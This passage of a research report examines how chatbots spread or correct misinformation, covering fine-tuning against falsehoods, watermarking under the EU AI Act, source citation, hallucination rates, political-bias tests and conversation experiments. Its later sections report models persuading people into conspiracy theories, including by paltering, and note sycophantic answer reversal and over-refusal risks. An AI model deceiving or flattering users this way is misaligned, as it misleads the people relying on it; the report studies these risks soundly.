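2. Reviewers mark each claim as false and pair it with a correction. Developers store the pairs separately from ordinary training text and record where each one came from.
3. Developers mix the pairs into fine-tuning at 5–10% of the text, spread over the whole run. The training rewards the model for correcting the claim or declining to engage, and penalises it for endorsing the claim.
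4. Testers check whether the model rejects falsehoods that it didn't see in training.
5. After release, developers watch for new falsehoods and add "booster" doses.

Raza and colleagues tried this on four small, downloadable models, using 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. On average, the share of 200 unseen false claims that the models rejected rose from 46% to 76%. The table shows how the amount of false claims in the mix affected one of the models, Mistral-7B. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

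| Share of labelled falsehoods | Unseen false claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%, and at 20% the model scored 3 points lower on general knowledge. Some of the skill carried over to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political ones. The original models had rejected 42–51% of false claims across all subjects.

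However, every claim the models learnt to judge was false, and the ordinary questions came from a reading-comprehension set, so a model could have learnt simply to reject any claim put to it. The test of 200 claims can't detect this because, like NewsGuard's audits, it contained only false claims. TruthfulQA doesn't rule it out either, since a habit of contradicting popular beliefs would also help there. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model will refuse legitimate questions, such as those about vaccines, but their tests didn't measure it. An easy improvement would be to add true but unlikely-sounding claims to both the training and the test.

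Immunization is still the most direct attempt here to reverse the loop at the point where models learn from text, because it uses falsehoods in the training text to teach models to contradict them. The main difficulty is that new falsehoods appear faster than anyone can label them, and most fact-checking is in a few widely spoken languages.

### Marking what models write

Developers who want to keep generated text out of later training must first recognise it. Wang and colleagues' remedy of returning human text to every round of training also requires this, unless the text predates chatbots. Wording alone is a poor clue, so the alternative is to have models mark their output.

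A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 will be favoured. The odds of getting 130 or more by chance are below one in 50,000.

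Editing weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half of those 200 words, the expected count drops to 115 at best, and about one human text in 50 scores that high by chance. A filter that deleted every page scoring 115 or more would therefore delete about 20 million of every billion human-written pages. Short answers contain too few words to test, and names, dates and quotations can't carry the pattern because the model can't vary their wording.

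A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, stating that an AI system produced or altered it. The signature reveals tampering with the note but can't prevent its removal. These records work poorly for chatbot answers, because someone who copies a paragraph into a web page doesn't copy the attached record. Companies can also log what their models write so that others can check a passage against the log. The legal news site Mondaq describes logging as the fallback for content such as text, where neither watermarks nor attached records are reliable. However, a log of answers may contain private conversations, and storing only coded fingerprints of passages makes reworded text harder to find.

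Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Content published before the duty took effect doesn't need a mark, which leaves several years of unmarked model text on the web.

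Companies can comply by following a voluntary code, which calls for them to use both signed records and watermarks, leave existing marks in place and offer the public a free detector, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC also notes that no current technique meets all four of the law's criteria for marking, which are effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. The companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, a developer who wanted to check two billion crawled pages against ten companies' detectors would have to run 20 billion checks. Shared technology would reduce that number. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI and NVIDIA among Google's partners on transparency tools.

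By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to the European Commission (2026). The makers of Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were not among them. The law applies to companies that offer systems in the EU whether or not they sign, but it is much harder to enforce against a propaganda network such as CopyCop, which runs models on its own machines. Marks will therefore be most common on text from companies that cooperate and least common on deliberate disinformation.

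The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that publishers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Media companies don't have to label such text if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Developers therefore can't assume that an unlabelled news article contains no generated text.

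Marking could still weaken the loop. In the first section's example, where g is 0.8 and pasted answers account for half of it, removing all of them from later training would lower the long-run skew from 5 points to 1.67. If marks survived on only half of the pasted text, the skew would be 2.5 points. Removing marked text would still leave what people write in their own words after a chatbot has misled them.

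A mark on a text shows that a model wrote it, but not whether it is true. If chatbots became more accurate than the average web page, a developer who removed all marked text would also remove corrections and might make the next model worse. A better approach is to use the marks to limit how much generated text enters the training data, and to check the generated text that is kept for falsehoods as carefully as human text.

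### Who decides what counts as propaganda

All of these repairs except marking require someone to judge which text is false or slanted, and that person may be wrong or have an agenda. Tilde set out to remove Kremlin propaganda but also removed Russian documents on LGBT topics, both friendly and hostile. Its use of a regulator's blocklist may seem reasonable in Latvia, but a Russian developer who used the blocklist of Russia's regulator would remove independent reporting on the war.

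Leaving the text alone isn't neutral either, because an unfiltered collection reflects who publishes most, who censors rivals and who charges for access. Wack made a similar point about search engines, telling NPR that unbiased information "was never really a state of affairs". This is a good reason to think developers can't avoid choosing what models learn from, but it doesn't show that any particular filter is fair.

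Developers can make the judgment less political by asking where a text came from instead of whether its opinion is acceptable. People who disagree about China's government can still agree that several newspapers printed the same official script. But origin is sometimes disputed too. For example, Li and colleagues' count of state-controlled pages depended on which year's labels they used.

Raza and colleagues would limit immunization to claims that fact-checkers have clearly discredited, send contested ones to human reviewers, and keep a public record of every falsehood they use. This works for a fabricated story about a Danish flight instructor, but it does little about slanted text, which may contain no false statements. The choice of falsehoods can also introduce slant. If most of the labelled claims came from one party's supporters, the model might learn to treat that party as unreliable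 in general, and Graham and colleagues' experiments suggest that 200 one-sided examples can be enough to shift a model's political slant. Testers should therefore measure an immunized model's slant as well as its accuracy.

Openness helps with all of these methods. Outsiders can criticise Tilde's decision about LGBT topics because the company published it. Meta told NPR that its protections include filtering the data its models learn from, but nobody can check that filter for bias without knowing what it removes.

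When people disagree about values, adding text is easier to defend than removing it, because the disputed text stays in the collection and a later developer can undo a mistake. Removal is easiest to justify for copied government scripts, because others can check where they came from. Labelling debunked fabrications may be more useful than leaving them out of the training text, provided the model also learns to recognise claims that are surprising but true.

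## Making answers accurate and even-handed

Developers can improve a chatbot's answers without changing the text it learnt from by rewriting its instructions, changing how it searches and deciding when it should decline to answer. Users can also get better answers by changing how they ask. One question from NPR's test, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", shows what a good answer requires and where it can go wrong.

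### Noticing the premise

Russia shelled the monastery in June 2026, and Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine. The question is about Ukraine's motive, so the easiest reply is a plausible one, such as a military target nearby. A chatbot that gives this reply accepts the false claim without stating it. All six chatbots in the test avoided this. Gemini, for example, traced the claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame, NPR reports.

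A developer can make this step explicit by having the model first turn the question into a statement, "Ukraine bombed the monastery", and check it. This also keeps the premise out of the search. A search for Ukraine's reasons will probably bring up pages by people who assume Ukraine did it, while a search for who hit the monastery should find the evidence on both sides.

Developers should pair each test question that has a false premise with a similarly worded one whose premise is true, such as "Why did Russia shell the monastery?", because a model that challenges premises too readily will also dispute true ones.

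### Choosing sources and sticking to them

After searching, the chatbot has to decide which pages to trust. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied this step in the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and collected the 7,583 summaries that appeared. They rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1 and Facebook at 0.41. The pages cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the first page. Social media and video sites made up 14% of the cited pages and 41% of the ordinary results.

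The researchers then had a language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%.

The true rate may be lower, partly because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the other failures were weather forecasts that had changed before the researchers fetched the page. The rate for political searches was about 6%.

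A test by the AI company Oumi agrees quite well with Xu's study, although its result looks much worse. Oumi put 1,609 factual questions to AI Overviews and found that 91% of the summaries contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Summaries in Xu's study contained about 13 claims on average, so even if most claims have support, many summaries will contain at least one that doesn't. Every claim had support in 42% of Xu's summaries, and in 43% of the summaries that Oumi found correct.

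Support also got worse as accuracy improved. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that Oumi's questions came from an OpenAI test that contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Errors in the test's answers would affect the 91% accuracy figure more than the 56% support figure, because Oumi checked support against the cited pages.

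A claim can match its cited source and still be false. If a summary cited a Kremlin outlet on the monastery and repeated its story faithfully, Xu's method would count every claim as supported. The study also found that the credibility of the sources hardly predicted whether the claims had support (a correlation of 0.045), and Xu and colleagues conclude that better sources alone are unlikely to reduce the number of unsupported claims. They may be right, but better sources could still make the supported claims more accurate, which the study didn't measure.

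The chatbots in NPR's test cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on stories that few other sites cover, which are harder to debunk anyway.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much, since Claude's answers hardly changed when the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites in an experiment. Rating outlets also has limits, because reputable outlets sometimes repeat false stories. A developer could instead have the chatbot look for each report's original source. If 20 pages repeat one state news agency's account of the shelling, they count as one piece of evidence, while a reporter at the scene and a photograph of the debris would be two more. ChatGPT did something similar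 when NPR asked about the Taiwanese petition, noting that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

AI companies also rely on users to check the sources, but readers who don't click a link can't tell when the cited page contradicts the summary. Google argued before a Munich court that users could check the sources, but the court still found it liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

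### Comparing languages

Judging by the study of Latvia's election, someone who asks about the monastery in Russian will probably get more Russian state sources than someone who asks in English. A developer can have the chatbot search in Ukrainian and English whatever language the question is in, and a bilingual user can ask in both of their languages.

If the two answers disagree, the user knows to look further. Agreement is less informative because the Pravda network publishes the same stories in dozens of languages.

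### Guessing and declining

If the evidence doesn't settle a question, a chatbot can guess or decline to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

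The table shows what these rates mean for 100 questions. The figures for Opus follow from its guessing rate and its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Someone who uses Argon instead of Opus avoids 15 wrong answers but gives up 17 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and declining counts as zero. A model that has probability p of being right should answer only if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, which means

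$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold rises to 80%. With the rounded figures in the table, Opus is the best choice when c is below about 0.6, Carbon when c is between 0.6 and about 3.3, and Argon when c is higher. A quiz player would therefore choose a different model from someone asking about a drug dose.

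Many tests set c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages developers to train models that attempt every question.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In early September 2026, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' rankings, at 1%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. But developers can reduce guessing without losing accuracy, as OpenAI did when it cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis measures these rates on hard questions, so they don't show how often chatbots guess in everyday use.

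A user who asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery already believes that it did, and simply refusing to answer leaves that belief in place. After NPR told Microsoft which of its AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. Users now see only the ordinary links, which sometimes contain only the false story.

Users lose less information when a chatbot declines to answer only part of a question rather than all of it. For example, a chatbot could state that Russia shelled the monastery and add, if the evidence is unclear, that it doesn't know whether the gunners were aiming at it.

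### Putting the correction first

An answer can include the right warning and still mislead people who don't read to the end. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France first mentioned the lack of official confirmation in the sixth paragraph, under "Context & caveats", and repeated the warning at the end. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it does much good after an answer has repeated the false claim several times.

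NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Developers could go further by scoring the first two sentences of each answer on their own. This would show what a hurried reader learns and what spreads when someone pastes only the opening into a post.

The opening should also give the true account before it mentions the false one. In Liu's experiment, where articles fed into later ones, a false detail could spread even as fewer articles endorsed it. An answer that starts "Russian forces shelled the monastery" is less likely to spread a false detail this way than one that starts with Russia's accusation.

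### Asking for a second look

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that users usually get a better answer if they ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He calls this a "second whack". The advice comes from his own extensive use of these tools.

Asking for a second look could also lead a sycophantic chatbot to abandon a correct answer, because it may respond as if the user disagreed. If three quarters of first answers are correct, as in NPR's test, spoiling 1% of the correct answers cancels out fixing 3% of the wrong ones. For example, if a second look fixes 40% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the correct ones, accuracy rises from 75% to about 81%. If it spoils 15%, accuracy falls to just under 74%. A fair test of Caulfield's advice would therefore include second looks at correct answers as well as wrong ones. Users can reduce the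 risk by asking for the evidence on both sides without hinting at which answer they want.

### Measuring political slant

The question of who shelled the monastery has a correct answer, but questions about abortion or taxes depend largely on values. On those questions, developers want a chatbot to treat each side fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic published ways to measure this fairness in autumn 2025.

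OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. One question about the Mexican border mentions "racist border militarization", for instance, and another describes an invasion. GPT-5 then scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five problems:

- dismissing the user's view
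- echoing the user's view in stronger language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models on this measure of bias. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew the most biased answers.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

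Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests instead, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Llama 4 66%.

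In both tests, a company's own model graded that company's products. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% it observed among human graders in a similar test. But models that learnt from similar text may share a slant, so agreement doesn't show that they are right. The two graders also made different mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 passing some pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with other graders.

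Both tests focus on American politics, and OpenAI's leaves out answers that use web search. They would therefore miss most of the slant described earlier, such as Chinese-language answers that are more favorable to China's government, or answers that draw on state media found through retrieval.

Developers can reduce slant through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. Anthropic uses it to tell Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms and to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise. The company found that these instructions can make a substantial difference. Andrew Hall and two co-authors also got more neutral answers from many models by making a small change to the prompt, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

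### What the American government requires

The American government has made even-handedness a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, sets two rules. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

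The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. They can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt or test results, so the order allows some slant if developers are open about it.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order. Companies must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, for which the guidance suggests using pairs of political prompts like Anthropic's. Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves. Brookings questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice.

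Agencies now word the requirement differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" after companies complained. Its new contract clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but it also lets the government run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon has kept both of the order's principles and calls compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

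The ban on building in partisan judgments covers only what developers do intentionally. A model that has picked up a foreign government's slant from its training text wouldn't violate that ban, though it might violate the truth-seeking requirement. According to OMB's guidance, some agencies will need to compare a model's performance across languages, which could reveal such a slant.

### When balance misleads

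A chatbot that tries to be even-handed might answer the monastery question like this: "Ukraine says that Russian forces shelled the monastery. Russia says that Ukraine was responsible. Each side blames the other, and claims made in wartime are hard to verify." Each sentence is true, and each side gets equal space, but a reader will probably conclude that the two accounts are about equally likely. If the evidence makes Russian responsibility 95% likely, that answer leaves the reader's estimate off by 45 percentage points.

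This is false balance, and a test for even-handedness can reward it. A paired-prompt test might ask a model to explain why Russia was responsible in one prompt and why Ukraine was in another. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would score well. A model that wrote the first essay and corrected the premise of the second request would score worse, although its answers would be more accurate. The Ukrainian-language model Lapa made a similar mistake with the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime.

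Both companies try to prevent this in their guidelines. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Someone still has to decide which disputes qualify, and neither test checks that decision.

A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake by treating an open question as settled. It should therefore decide how much balance is appropriate for each claim rather than for the whole answer. For example, it may be settled who shelled the monastery while the reason remains in doubt. Whether other countries should respond by sending Ukraine more weapons is partly a question of values, so the chatbot should set out both sides.

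### Can a chatbot be neutral?

OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, and the executive order also treats neutrality as a standard developers can meet. The test results give this view some support. Different graders mostly agreed, and the gap between Llama 4's 66% and Gemini's 97% suggests that developers can do much better or worse. Even without a perfect definition of neutrality, a developer can see when a model writes a full essay for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

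One objection to testing for neutrality is that every test depends on choices that aren't neutral. Someone has to pick the topics, decide which views are legitimate and choose the wording that counts as neutral. A position in the middle of American politics may be far from the middle elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that the more aspects a test covers, the fewer models will pass it. Even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score.

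These objections show that nobody can certify a chatbot as neutral in general, but a developer can still use the comparisons to find and reduce unequal treatment of two parties in one country. The harder disagreements are about which questions the evidence has settled, because that determines where a chatbot should be balanced and where it should correct the user. Developers could publish which questions they treat as settled and why, so that people who think a question is still open can challenge them.

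## Correcting false beliefs in conversation

A developer can get a chatbot to contradict a falsehood by repairing its training text and instructions. But the loop reverses only if people who believe the falsehood then change their minds. In most experiments since 2024, people have done so, though usually only partly. The experiments also show that a chatbot can teach a falsehood about as easily as correct one.

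### Arguing with believers

Many psychologists doubted that facts could weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, because such beliefs seemed to meet a need, such as feeling in control or unique. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether earlier corrections had instead failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and have their own reasons for believing it, so a standard rebuttal leaves many of those reasons unanswered.

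Researchers asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something else. Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, belief fell by about 20% among those who discussed their theory. On a 0–100 scale, it fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought it was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% still rated their theory at or above the midpoint.

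The effect hadn't clearly faded when the researchers asked again ten days and two months later. It was weaker (5.8 points) for people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, and stronger for people who trusted AI and institutions.

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief with one group and discussed working from home with another. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Arguing lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and by 9.3 points more than the statement did. People who read the statement also knew which answer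 the researchers would approve of, so most of the effect can't be a wish to please them.

The experiment also shows why it would be hard to correct false beliefs with a standard leaflet. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians, 60% were made by only one person.

Average belief among the people who argued with Claude fell from 82 to 67 and was 70 a month later, so four fifths of the change remained. By Rabb and colleagues' preferred method, which takes more account of the control group, 49% remained. This figure is lower mainly because belief in the control group had also fallen by then. The conversation didn't clearly change participants' average opinion of Jews, but it raised opinion by 7 points among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view. It reduced belief less among the most antisemitic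 participants.

Models have fewer published rebuttals to learn from when a conspiracy theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. The method also worked on these new theories, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. But journalists worldwide were covering the shooting, so the result may not extend to data voids.

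### Arguing for the conspiracy

None of this shows that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, since a model that is good at finding arguments might be just as persuasive when it argues for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

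Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept those who rated their belief in it between 25% and 75%, and randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o that argued either for the theory or against it. In the first experiment, the model had almost all its safeguards removed and was allowed to lie. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.7. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%.

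Debunking a theory more often persuaded people to abandon it, while promoting one more often made them a little more inclined to believe it. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose by 0.51 on a seven-point scale after talking to it, compared with 0.37 after debunking. They didn't consider it more biased. The researchers suggest that participants preferred it partly because they had picked theories they found somewhat credible, which the debunking model had to contradict. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings could therefore end up rewarding it for misleading them.

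In the second experiment, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI sold to developers. It promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and the results were similar. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one. As in Allan's experiments on stereotypes, people's beliefs shifted in the direction of the advice.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and some of its successors refuse more often. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. Those topics are far more extreme than the claim that the moon landing was faked, so a model that refuses them may still argue for that claim.

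### Undoing the damage

The researchers couldn't leave participants with a false belief, so they corrected everyone who had heard the case for a theory. Participants first read that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Costello and colleagues estimated that belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 14.6 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

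The correction thus more than cancelled the rise in belief. But people who had heard only the case against their theory ended 12 to 13 points below where they started, and those who were misled first and then corrected ended 6 points higher than that in the first experiment and almost 10 points higher in the second. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the misleading conversation may well have had an effect that the correction didn't remove. However, the correcting chatbot also had a narrower task, which was to correct particular claims rather than make the whole case against the theory.

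The circumstances were unusually favourable to correction:

- Participants had been unsure to begin with, and had held their new belief for only a few minutes.
- They knew that the first chatbot had misled them.
- The second chatbot knew exactly what the first had told them.

Someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot in March and sees a correction in June has none of these advantages, and may not even remember where the belief came from. The experiment also had no group that received the admission without the rebuttal, so it can't show how much of the fall came from the facts. To find out, researchers could separately vary the delay, the admission and the second chatbot's access to the transcript, and ask people again a month later.

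### An instruction to be accurate

For the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues added a few sentences to the standard model's instructions, telling it to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. To check whether it complied, they had a search-connected model from the AI company Perplexity score each of its factual claims from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

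| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Accuracy of claims, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy of claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | 70 | −12.1 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | 77 | −12.9 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | 90 | −11.2 | 91 |

The instruction cut the promoting effect by more than half and left debunking about as strong as before. It worked partly by making the model change sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it should have promoted a theory, the evaluator found no real attempt to do so. The model often started out in favour, then drifted into arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. If x is the average change in the other 85%, then

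$$0.85x - 0.15 \times 14.4 = 4.8$$

which makes x about 8 points. So when the model did argue for the theory, it was still about two thirds as persuasive as the standard version had been. (The paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its other figures suggest that 67% is what remained.) Slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 came from weaker arguments, and the rest from the model changing sides.

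As far as the researchers can tell, the remaining 8 points come mostly from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Suppose a user wonders whether there was a plot to kill President Kennedy, one of the most popular theories in the experiments. A chatbot can truthfully reply that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that there probably was one, but leave out that this conclusion rested largely on a sound recording, which a scientific panel rejected as evidence three years later.

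An instruction to be accurate can't prevent this, because it applies to each statement separately, while the deception comes from which statements the model selects and what it puts next to them. The model also didn't depend much on false claims. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

A developer could go further and tell the model to include the strongest evidence against whatever it is arguing. A grader would then have to judge whether the answer as a whole leaves readers with a belief that the full evidence supports. Costello and colleagues didn't test this, and they present their own instruction as a proof of concept rather than a safeguard. Such an instruction helps a company that wants an honest chatbot, but a propagandist who runs a model on his own machine will leave it out.

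### Asking questions instead

A chatbot that supplies no facts can't use true ones to mislead people. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, built a chatbot that only asks questions. It asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then asked about their doubts. Two other groups used no chatbot; one wrote down their reasons for believing, and the other wrote down their doubts.

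Belief fell in all three groups, and the chatbot did no better than the writing tasks. The chatbot had no clear effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies. A fourth group wrote about their doubts on harmless food claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much.

The conversations may not have caused all of these falls in belief. The researchers selected people who had just given a statement a high rating, and such people tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. The researchers did not include a control group that only rated the statement twice. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which did have a control group, belief fell by only 1% to 3% without a relevant conversation.

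Even if the effect is real, it is poorly suited to reversing the loop, because such questions seem to weaken true and false beliefs alike. They could make people less certain without making them more accurate. To move someone towards the truth, a chatbot has to tell them something about the subject.

### When people think the chatbot is biased

People listen less to a source they consider hostile, and American politicians increasingly describe chatbots that way. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured how such accusations affect a chatbot's ability to correct false beliefs. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds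 of conversation.

Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learnt from sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one.

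Warned participants wrote more and argued back more. The warnings affected Democrats and Republicans about equally, as far as the numbers allow a comparison. A general message that AI models can be biased and that companies try to fix this weakened the chatbots' corrections less than the warnings did, so companies can probably be open about bias in general without losing much of their chatbots' power to correct people.

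With the warning, the correction was weaker but went in the same direction. A change of 0.86 instead of 1.20 means that the link from answer to belief works at 72% of its former strength. Suppose the correcting loop from the first section, where g is −0.5, runs entirely through readers' beliefs. The warning would then bring g to −0.36, and the long-run skew would be 0.74 points instead of 0.67. The loop would still remove about a quarter of the skew that arrives from outside, compared with a third without the warning.

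The real loss may be a little larger. All participants started with the misconception, and nobody rated it twice without a conversation, so part of the change in each group may come from answering again. If that accounts for 0.2 points in each group, the warning cut the remaining change by 34%.

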